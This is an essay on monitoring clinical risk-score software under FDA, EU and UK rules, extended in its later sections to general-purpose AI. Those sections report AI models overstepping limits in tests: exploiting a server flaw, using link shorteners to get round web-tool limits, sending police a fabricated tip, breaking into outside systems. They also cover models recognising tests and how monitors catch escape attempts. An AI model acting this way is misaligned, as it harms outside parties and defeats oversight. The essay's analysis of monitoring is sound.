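Since December 2016, American law has excluded five kinds of software from the definition of a device. Slides from the FDA list them as software for hospital administration, healthy living, electronic patient records, storing or displaying data, and some clinical decision support. The exclusion for decision support matters most for risk scores. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

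1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to that person.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA published its interpretation of these criteria in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the agency said that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, which made almost every clinical prediction model a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the 2026 version drops this statement. The agency also now chooses not to regulate some software that gives a single output, but it has not conceded that such software meets the criterion, so it could reverse this policy.

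Whether software is regulated as a device now often depends on how quickly a clinician must act. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's view that clinicians may not have a chance to review the reasoning of software for time-critical decisions, so such software can fail the fourth criterion. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", but it gives examples. One, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which remains a device. The CITI Program, which runs courses for researchers, also lists sepsis alerts as devices. A ten-year score like QRISK2 could therefore go unregulated if doctors can see how it works, but a sepsis model that rescores patients every 15 minutes should still count as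 a device.

The FDA is concerned about urgent decisions partly because of automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency still cites only a 2004 aeronautics article to support its concern. That article is weak evidence, but the concern is sound, since biased predictions misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

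Software that analyzes a patient's chart to predict disease can be regulated even if it runs inside a health record, because the exclusion for patient records covers only storing and displaying the chart. Epic nevertheless brought its sepsis model into hospitals without FDA clearance. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so a vendor can interpret the criteria itself and wait to see whether the agency disagrees.

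The rules leave a larger gap for models that hospitals build for themselves. The FDA aims its rules at companies that sell devices and has mostly left hospitals' own software alone, although such software is common. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

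### What the FDA can demand of a maker

Suppose a hospital's laboratory changes the unit in which it reports creatinine, and a commercial sepsis model with FDA clearance starts to underestimate the risk for patients with failing kidneys. Besides device reports and recalls, the FDA has four tools that might reveal this fault.

Quality-system rules apply to nearly every device maker, and since February 2026 they have followed the international standard ISO 13485. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* lists the relevant clauses, which require a maker to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and improve them. A complaint can be a phone call, so if a nurse calls about an odd score, the maker has to consider it. But a score that is too low seldom prompts a call. The rules also require new testing when a maker changes the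 design, but Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that performance can drift without any such change, as in the example, where only the laboratory has changed anything.

Manufacturers don't always follow the complaint rules. RAPS reports that complaint handling and feedback are among the problems FDA inspectors have recorded most often under the new system.

Special controls are extra requirements for one type of medium-risk device. The FDA wrote a set of them in 2018 when it authorized the Hypotension Prediction Index, which uses the pressure wave in a patient's artery to warn that blood pressure is about to fall. Any later product of the same type has to meet them as well. The maker must:

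- describe its checks on the quality of the sensor data, and how user error or a failed component would affect accuracy;
- validate the algorithm on an independent set of data;
- show that the output stays consistent across the range of data sources and data quality found in real use;
- assess the risk that users will misread the output;
- state the model's key assumptions and its expected performance on the label.

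These are good questions to ask about implausible outputs. If a similar rule had applied to the sepsis model, the third item might have led its maker to test what happens when creatinine arrives in the wrong unit. However, the maker answers all of the questions before the first sale, and none of them requires it to measure anything afterward. The law lists post-market surveillance and patient registries as possible special controls, so the FDA could require all makers of a given type of prediction model to monitor their models' inputs.

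The FDA can also order a study of a device that is already on sale if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to begin, and the study can normally last up to three years. This is the only one of the four instruments that could force a maker to compare the device's scores with patient outcomes at many hospitals. But the FDA needs a reason to order a study, and it would have no reason to suspect the creatinine fault. A study that reported only overall averages could also miss the fault. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA can make a study a condition of approval, but this affects few AI products. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that over 96% of them arrive by the less demanding 510(k) route.

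The newest instrument, the predetermined change control plan, lets a maker get approval in advance for changes it expects to make. The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*. Suppose the maker of a sepsis model plans to retrain it each year. Its plan could work like this:

1. The maker names the change: new training data, with the same inputs and the same purpose.
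2. It describes the test: 20,000 recent hospital stays from five hospitals.
3. It sets the conditions for release: AUROC may fall by no more than 0.01, and the model must flag at least 50% of sepsis cases in every age group.
4. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new application. If not, the old version stays in use.

In Boston, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model flagged only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, so it would have failed the third step. A maker could also add direction tests, which check that the predicted risk doesn't fall as a patient gets worse. Such a plan can catch faults that an update introduces, as well as older faults that the tests reveal. But the plan is voluntary, and it doesn't cover changes that the hospital makes, so it would miss the switch to a new creatinine unit.

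### Monitoring guidance that is still a draft

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from design to use. According to 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*, it covers how and when makers should describe their plans for monitoring performance after sale. A maker that followed it would tell the FDA in advance how it planned to detect a decline in performance, but FDA guidance is only a recommendation, even when final.

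The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version of the guidance on the agency's B-list, for documents it will publish if resources allow. A few days after that fiscal year ended in September 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the priorities for 2027. The guidance still seems to be a draft almost two years on.

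On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure how well AI medical devices perform in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists performance measures, data sources and triggers for reassessment among the topics. Comments closed on December 1.

Device makers replied that the quality-system rules were enough. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, argued that companies already assess device logs and complaints. Complaints would probably not expose the creatinine fault, but a chart of the logged inputs would show it on the first day. The quality-system rules don't require anyone to make that chart. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and care providers, sided with industry in opposing a new framework but, unlike the others, accepted mandatory post-market studies for high-risk devices.

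The American Hospital Association asked for new standards for vendors that would set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It also wanted device reports to include fields for the stability of an algorithm and for differences between the training data and real patients. These fields would help investigators, but the nurse or doctor who reports an odd score will rarely know what to enter. The medical informatics association AMIA asked for hospitals to share data with one another, according to its *Washington Download* (2025). Sharing data would help with faults too rare for one hospital to recognize.

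### The discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question. The agency had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices by then, but none with generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Most prediction models don't use generative AI, but some are starting to, such as the version of COMPOSER in which a language model searches doctors' notes for signs of sepsis.

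The paper grades risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a risk score for future heart disease, which leaves the decision to the reader, and software that tells a patient to go to the emergency room. The law firm also describes several ways to monitor a device after sale. They would work quite differently on an ordinary risk score:

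- Periodic re-benchmarking repeats a fixed test. It would show that an update had made the model worse. But the test sends the model clean data, so a model that gets the wrong units at one hospital would pass.
- In sample-based review, clinicians check some of the outputs. They could spot a score that contradicts the chart, but the sample has to be large. If one score in 1,000 is implausible, a review of 300 scores has only a 26% chance of including even one. A review of 3,000 has a 95% chance.
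- Monitoring for drift would catch the change of unit if it covered the inputs at each hospital.

The FDA also asks how a device maker should detect changes in a model it licenses from another company. If a hospital's software relies on a language model and the model's developer updates it without warning, the software's output can change even though neither the hospital nor the device maker changed anything. One idea is for the model's developer to describe the model to the FDA in a confidential file.

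The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. The American Hospital Association had suggested a similar trade in 2025, in which vendors that submit detailed monitoring plans would file fewer 510(k) applications. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Caution is reasonable because monitoring can replace a test before sale only if it finds faults quickly, and simulations by Feng and colleagues showed that it can be slow when clinicians act on the predictions.

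RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had come in. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports using the two scales to plan evidence and monitoring, but not as a new system for classifying devices. It fears that sharp category lines would lead companies to design products around them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, also wants makers to be accountable and supports change control plans.

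Although there is agreement that makers are responsible, it is still unclear who does the work. Kellie Owens found in interviews that nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring in hospitals. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working, but "that's not always happening".

None of this is binding yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance, according to the agency's web page for the paper. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

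### The contract with ECRI

ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management reported that the nonprofit's head had mentioned the contract two weeks earlier but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of American hospitals and recruit members until March 2027. It will analyze 12 months of data on devices in use, then publish independent evaluations and interactive dashboards that anyone can consult. The aim is to catch drift and integration errors before they harm patients.

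Yesil calls this real-time surveillance, which seems optimistic. If data collection begins only when recruitment ends, the study won't have a full year of data until spring 2028. Such a study could miss a fault like the lost amiodarone code, which had no visible effect in its first year.

Still, ECRI could compare the same model across hospitals, which neither a single hospital nor a database of device reports can do. If a sepsis model flags 60% of cases at nine hospitals and 40% at the tenth, that suggests a fault at the tenth. For a fair comparison, ECRI will need to use the same definition of sepsis everywhere and allow for differences in patients and treatment. It will also need typical hospitals, but those that volunteer are likely to be the ones with staff to spare for monitoring, and faults may be more common elsewhere. Because the contract concerns devices, it may also leave out hospitals'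 own models and any software that the FDA doesn't regulate.

### Few devices have faced a test on patients

Researchers in the MIT Critical Care group looked for clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*).

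Radiology accounts for much of the gap. It makes up more than three-quarters of the devices, but only about three of its tools (0.3%) have a registered trial. In other specialties, about 31 of the 300 or so devices have one, or roughly one in ten. The search would have missed unregistered studies, and a trial with deaths as the outcome would make little sense for some devices with narrow uses, such as measuring an organ.

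A trial also can't prevent later faults in the data, like those behind QCovid's errors. But the lack of trials makes monitoring harder. If nobody has measured how much a model helps patients when it works, a hospital can't tell how much benefit is lost when it goes wrong, and has no figure to compare with the benefit it measures itself.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to actively collect data on their devices throughout each device's life. Their plan for collecting it must include indicators and thresholds, much like the charts with action limits that a hospital might use. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is above the lowest risk class, so the manufacturer of a sepsis model must also write regular safety reports.

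Great Britain's new post-market rules, which took effect on June 16, 2025, are similar. The table compares the duties for a typical prediction model that counts as a device.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's usual deadline for reporting a serious event | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Deadline if a patient died | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Duty to report a rise in less serious faults | No general duty | Yes | Yes |
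| Regular safety reports | Only for some devices | Yes | Yes |
| Models that a hospital builds for itself | Mostly left alone | The hospital must review experience and correct faults | Mostly left alone |

Trend reporting, the duty to report a rise in less serious faults, suits implausible outputs better than anything in the American rules. A single odd score that harmed nobody is not a serious incident. But suppose a maker that normally gets four complaints a month about odd scores gets 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one month in 1,100. If the fault could change the balance of benefit and risk, the maker has to tell the regulator, even though no patient has been harmed. The method depends on complaints, and the maker has to allow for growth in the number of hospitals using the model.

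European rules also cover models that hospitals build themselves. A hospital can build a device for its own patients without meeting most of the usual requirements, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. It must also review its experience with the device in clinical use and take corrective action. American hospitals have no comparable duty to the FDA.

The EU's AI Act will add to these duties. It treats most AI medical devices as high-risk and requires their makers to collect and analyze performance data for as long as the devices are in use. Hospitals will have to monitor the systems they run, tell the maker about risks and keep logs for at least six months. To avoid double reporting, device makers will report incidents under the AI Act only if they involve fundamental rights, for example when a model discriminates against an ethnic group. They will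 report the rest under the device rules.

The EU AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices have not yet taken effect. The Act set August 2, 2027, as their starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, to August 2, 2028.

For QRISK2, a tighter reporting deadline would have achieved little by itself. If TPP had accepted that a missed statin was a serious incident, it might have had to tell the regulator a few weeks earlier, but still only after it knew about the fault. The duty to collect data actively might have helped more, if TPP had met it by comparing SystmOne's scores with those of the online calculator.

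### Targeted surveillance or a duty for every maker

The FDA built its frameworks for devices that don't change, according to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), by the think tank Paragon Health Institute, starts from the same difficulty. The institute considers testing before sale necessary but not sufficient, because some AI faults take time to appear or occur irregularly. It is especially concerned about systems that keep updating themselves, and wants surveillance aimed where it is most needed.

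There are good reasons for this. A program that measures the size of a heart chamber doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that decides which patients a nurse sees first. Every extra monitoring chart also produces false alarms, and hospitals have few people to investigate them. ArentFox Schiff argues that regulating AI throughout its life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over many products and a small one can't.

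Choosing which models to monitor is difficult. A regulator looking for dangerous AI in 2010 would probably not have picked QRISK2, a published formula that never changed by itself, that doctors could check by hand, and that made predictions over ten years. Yet its scores were wrong for up to seven years because of the software around it. Device reports are a poor guide to such faults, because people rarely report a score that looks normal. Regulators will keep missing errors of this kind if they monitor only models that already seem risky.

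Requiring every maker to run basic checks need not cost much. At the Mayo Clinic team's pace, routine checks of one model at 200 hospitals would occupy one to two full-time employees at the vendor, and software could do much of the work. The checks could cover the number of scores, the share of missing values and the distribution of each important input at each hospital. Hospitals could send the vendor daily summaries without sharing patients' records. The FDA could then reserve expensive outcome studies for models that strongly affect treatment.

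On this evidence, requiring modest monitoring from every manufacturer and adding targeted studies looks better than relying on targeted studies alone. The requirement would still cover only products that meet the legal definition of a device. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". If monitoring becomes compulsory only for devices, makers of risk scores will have another reason to keep their products outside the definition, for instance by removing the word "sepsis" from an alert and calling it a general sign of deterioration.

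## What monitoring of general-purpose AI could borrow

Most checks on risk scores assume that a model has one task, a fixed list of inputs and a numerical output. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, can summarize a patient's chart, write code and fill in a web form. Some of these checks still work on a general-purpose model, mainly where software can compare part of the output with a known fact or a list of permitted actions. Hospitals already use language models for such tasks, so they offer a first test of which checks transfer.

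### Checking prose

Software can extract facts from a discharge letter drafted by a language model and test them, even though the letter has no risk score that could fall outside 0% to 100%. For example, a dose rule can stop a draft that lists "methotrexate 15 mg daily" for a patient with arthritis before a doctor signs it. Patients take low-dose methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and some have died after taking it every day. Similar rules can catch a follow-up appointment dated before the discharge or a creatinine result with the wrong unit. They miss well-formed but false sentences, such as one stating that a patient with an allergy has none.

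To catch false sentences, a hospital can compare each claim with the chart, as Stanford does in its monthly reports, or ask the model the same question several times. The University of California, San Diego, uses a language model to prepare SEP-1 reports on sepsis care. Noori and colleagues logged 3,766 of the model's answers to 17 questions. Pairs of answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant but only 86.4% on signs of infection. When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital, the model gave conflicting answers for 36.6% of patients. The notes may have been hard to interpret, because a patient who leaves the ward may only be going for a scan.

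The answers were unanimous for 83.6% of the combinations of patient and question. A hospital could accept those and send the other 16.4% to a person. Unlike COMPOSER's method of abstaining, this wouldn't need a reference group of familiar patients. However, unanimous answers can still be wrong, because a model that mistakes every trip to the scanner for a discharge will give the same wrong answer each time.

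### A jury of language models

Using different models as judges should catch some errors that one model repeats. The FDA is paying for a large test of this idea (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Cognita Imaging will have several language models grade radiology reports written by people and by AI, covering about 1 million exams. If the models disagree about something clinically important, a radiologist will decide whether the report is wrong, the models are wrong or the case is ambiguous. Studies with human readers usually cover only a few hundred exams, too few to include many rare errors. The 18-month contract began on June 22, 2026, and there are no results yet.

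The jury's value depends on how often its members make the same mistake. Suppose 20,000 of the million reports contain a serious error, and each of three judges misses 10% of those errors. If the judges err independently, all three will miss only about 20. But if half of each judge's misses are shared by all three, about 1,000 errors will get through. No radiologist will see those reports, because the judges agreed on them.

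Evidence from other tasks suggests that models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure comes from exam-style questions, so it may not apply to radiology reports, but errors also overlapped in Stanford's test on brain scans, where all five monitoring networks shared 23% of the commercial model's errors.

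Radiologists could look for shared errors by rereading a random sample of the reports on which the judges agreed. As with chest X-rays, the sample would have to be large, because in the example only about one such report in 1,000 would contain a serious error that every judge had missed.

### MedLog, an event log for medical AI

All of these checks need a record of what the model received and produced. Computer networks have long used syslog, a standard that lets many kinds of software record events in a common format. Noori and colleagues, a group of about 50 that includes employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google, propose a medical equivalent called MedLog, which creates a nine-field record each time a model runs. The examples below are invented.

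| Field | What it records | Example for a sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and event number | 3:15 a.m., event 48211 |
| Model | Name and version | Sepsis model, version 2 |
| User | The person or program that ran it | A job that runs every 15 minutes |
| Target | Whom or what the output concerns | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | The data the model received | Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL, six hours old |
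| Internal artifacts | Confidence, reasoning or intermediate steps | The inputs that raised the score most |
| Outputs | What staff could see | A score of 31 and an alert |
| Outcomes | What happened next | Antibiotics at 4:10 a.m. |
| Feedback | Ratings or comments | "Already treated" |

Software writes the first five fields when the model starts, so even a run that crashes leaves a record. It adds the other fields as their values become available, which may take weeks for an outcome.

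A log like this would have made the QRISK2 cleanup much easier. With the old inputs on file, TPP could have found every patient whose recorded diagnosis had not reached the calculator and rerun the formula with the correct data.

In trials, the log made it possible to measure the problems staff complained about. Staff at the Bern intensive care unit had noticed that BEACON often gave alarms just after a patient arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and the rate was about the same for patients who later got worse and those who didn't. The unit now withholds alerts during that hour, when doctors are already at the bedside.

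The largest trial covered 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model that estimates the risk that patients in New York will miss an appointment. For evening appointments, the average predicted risk was 31.7%, but patients missed 58.5% of them. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the gap of 27 percentage points barely changed the overall average.

A hospital that wants to find the cases its model missed has to log every run. In Ho Chi Minh City, a model used a pulse sensor to predict whether tetanus was getting worse, and the system made a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. The log therefore contains false alarms but not the declines the model missed.

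Logging every run takes storage. A hospital that runs a sepsis model on 500 patients every 15 minutes would create about 17.5 million records a year. At 5 kilobytes each, these would take up less than 100 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Logging a language model that reads half a megabyte of notes 10,000 times a day would take about 1.8 terabytes a year if the log copied everything. That is still affordable for most hospitals, though images would take far more space.

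Privacy is harder to manage. The log would hold patients' details and show which clinicians ignored which alerts, and staff may worry about how managers or lawyers would use it. Detailed records could also help an attacker copy the model or identify people whose data was used to train it. Bern stored pointers to entries in the hospital database instead of copies, which saves space and keeps patient data in one place. But if a laboratory later corrects a result, the pointer may lead to the corrected value instead of the one the model used, unless the database keeps both.

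Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full records during trials and after major updates, and sampling at other times. Sampling can miss a rare error entirely. If a hospital keeps 1% of its records and an error affects 20 predictions, there is an 82% chance that the sample will include none of them.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI companies keep similar logs, called transcripts, of their models' behavior in tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July 2026 and published some of the results on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

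In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip about seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

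A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a list of plausibility rules, because it covers only what someone thought to include. For actions, a developer can instead list approved sites and have software block submissions to all others. That would have stopped the tip even if nobody had thought of police forms. This rule is sensible for a test but would be too strict for many customers, who want an agent to book travel or order parts on sites nobody has approved in advance.

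The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

User complaints often expose faulty alerts in hospitals, but they could hardly have worked here. A nurse who sees an odd risk score knows that it came from a model, but someone who receives a web form usually can't tell whether a model sent it. Developers could make outside complaints much more useful by having agents identify themselves in everything they send. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that in another case the operator of a link-shortening service did contact Anthropic.

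Rijo also points out that the company did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of test runs were affected. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how common the behavior is. Device reports have the same problem.

### Stopping the task or the model

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It suspended a risky use and kept the model, much as a hospital might withhold a score for only some patients. Its new monitoring software blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the software would miss or how often it would block something harmless.

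Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gain internet access. When the check detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic suspension makes more sense in these tests than on a hospital ward, because a false alarm in a test wastes some computing time, while switching off a sepsis model could leave patients without correct alerts.

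Once a general-purpose model is on sale, a named person needs the authority to stop it, and that decision is harder than it is for a clinical prediction model. The same model may serve hospitals, banks and schools, so suspending it because of bad medical answers would interrupt work unrelated to medicine. Disabling one tool or one kind of use is usually better. The hospitals and companies that build on the model also need someone who can switch off their own service, since the developer may not know something is wrong with it.

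### Silent runs and charts of activity

Before releasing an update, a developer can test the new version silently by running it on copies of real requests without showing users the answers. This works well for questions and summaries. It is harder for agents, because each step depends on the one before. If the test software stops the agent from submitting a form, the agent never reaches the next page, but if the software lets the form through, the test is no longer silent because the submission is real.

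Several AI tests in 2026 reached people outside the test environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In other exercises, the testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Testers therefore need to check how well a test is isolated before they examine the agent's behavior.

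Control charts can also be used for general-purpose AI, but they are harder to interpret there. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a website where visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older people, which calls for no response, a rival's sale, which calls for retraining the model, or a changed data format, which calls for a repair. The chart would look the same in all three cases. Chatbot users also change what they ask about with every school term, election and new feature, so charts of topics or answer lengths will move constantly.

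Charts of specific actions are more useful. Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day and submit a web form in 2% of them. If the tasks are independent, the daily count will normally stay between about 906 and 1,094. An update that doubled the rate would be obvious on the first day, but a single form that sent a false tip to the police would not show up.

### Searching millions of transcripts

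A company can search its logs for incidents that triggered no alarm, but it will find them only if the search includes the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access.

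Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because a method that misses almost half of such incidents could still find all four known ones. Claude was also reviewing the behavior of other Claude models, and it may share some of their mistakes about what is acceptable. A person could read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared, as radiologists could with the reports on which a jury agreed.

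### What developers have to report

The false tip probably triggered no legal duty to report. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

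Both laws, like American device reporting, focus on severe harm, and a tip that landed in a spam folder harmed nobody. A duty like Europe's trend reporting for devices would suit a pattern of small unauthorized actions better than a rule about single severe incidents. The company would have to count those actions, which would also provide the missing rates.

Outsiders can sometimes report an incident before the developer does. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute released its own report on the Mythos 5 runs, more than two months before Anthropic's detailed assessment. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), one of its entries, covers three of the break-ins. The monitor draws on news coverage, so it includes only incidents that are already public.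 A closer equivalent of ECRI's network would also take confidential reports of near misses.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the same access that its own risk staff have. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

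METR's first reports show how much such access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the company's report alone would not have learned of this disagreement.

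Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and how they affected its findings, which is much better than leaving the evidence out without telling readers.

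OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It announced agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site assessment of how well the company's own tests detect behavior such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Short pilots also can't replace continuous monitoring, because they can't catch faults that updates introduce after the evaluators leave.

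QRISK2's formula was sound, but the software around it was faulty. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research similarly argues that many AI risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before its release, can't examine those procedures and controls, so the paper calls for embedding evaluators in the company.

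### Where the comparison breaks down

Medical plausibility rules rest on facts about the body. No living patient has a temperature of 60 °C, and a collapse in blood pressure is dangerous in any hospital. Essays, business plans and legal advice have no such limits. A developer can check that code runs and that quotations match their sources, but for many requests there is no fact to compare the answer with, and reasonable people would disagree about whether it was good.

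Developers also rarely learn what happened after someone used a model's answer. A hospital eventually finds out whether a patient had sepsis, but a chatbot's developer is unlikely to hear that a user followed its advice and lost a court case. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators use drift as a substitute. Drift is a poor substitute here because a general-purpose model can give bad answers from its first day without drifting at all.

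Monitoring can also change the behavior of the people and models being monitored. Users reword requests when a filter blocks them, and models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence about behavior in use. The problem is milder in medicine, where a patient's creatinine doesn't depend on what the hospital monitors. After BEACON's alarms in Bern, doctors did order more of the lactate tests that the model relies on, but they may have been reacting to the patient's condition rather than the alarm.

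General-purpose models may differ most from clinical prediction models in their variety of uses. The New York model had one narrow task and still failed badly on evening appointments without a visible change in its average performance. A general-purpose model has thousands of tasks, and its developer can't know what a wrong answer looks like in each, though an organization using the model for one task often can. San Diego's hospital staff, for example, can check answers about sepsis care against charts that the developer will never see. The most useful checks borrowed from medicine therefore belong with the hospital, bank or school that uses the model, while the developer is better placed to monitor actions, track versions and warn customers before updates.

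### An FDA for AI?

Some researchers want governments to borrow the whole system of approval and surveillance. In *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop argue for oversight modeled on the FDA's. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and regulators would have access to information throughout its life. The proposal is appealing because, in the incidents of 2026, the public depended largely on companies to investigate themselves.

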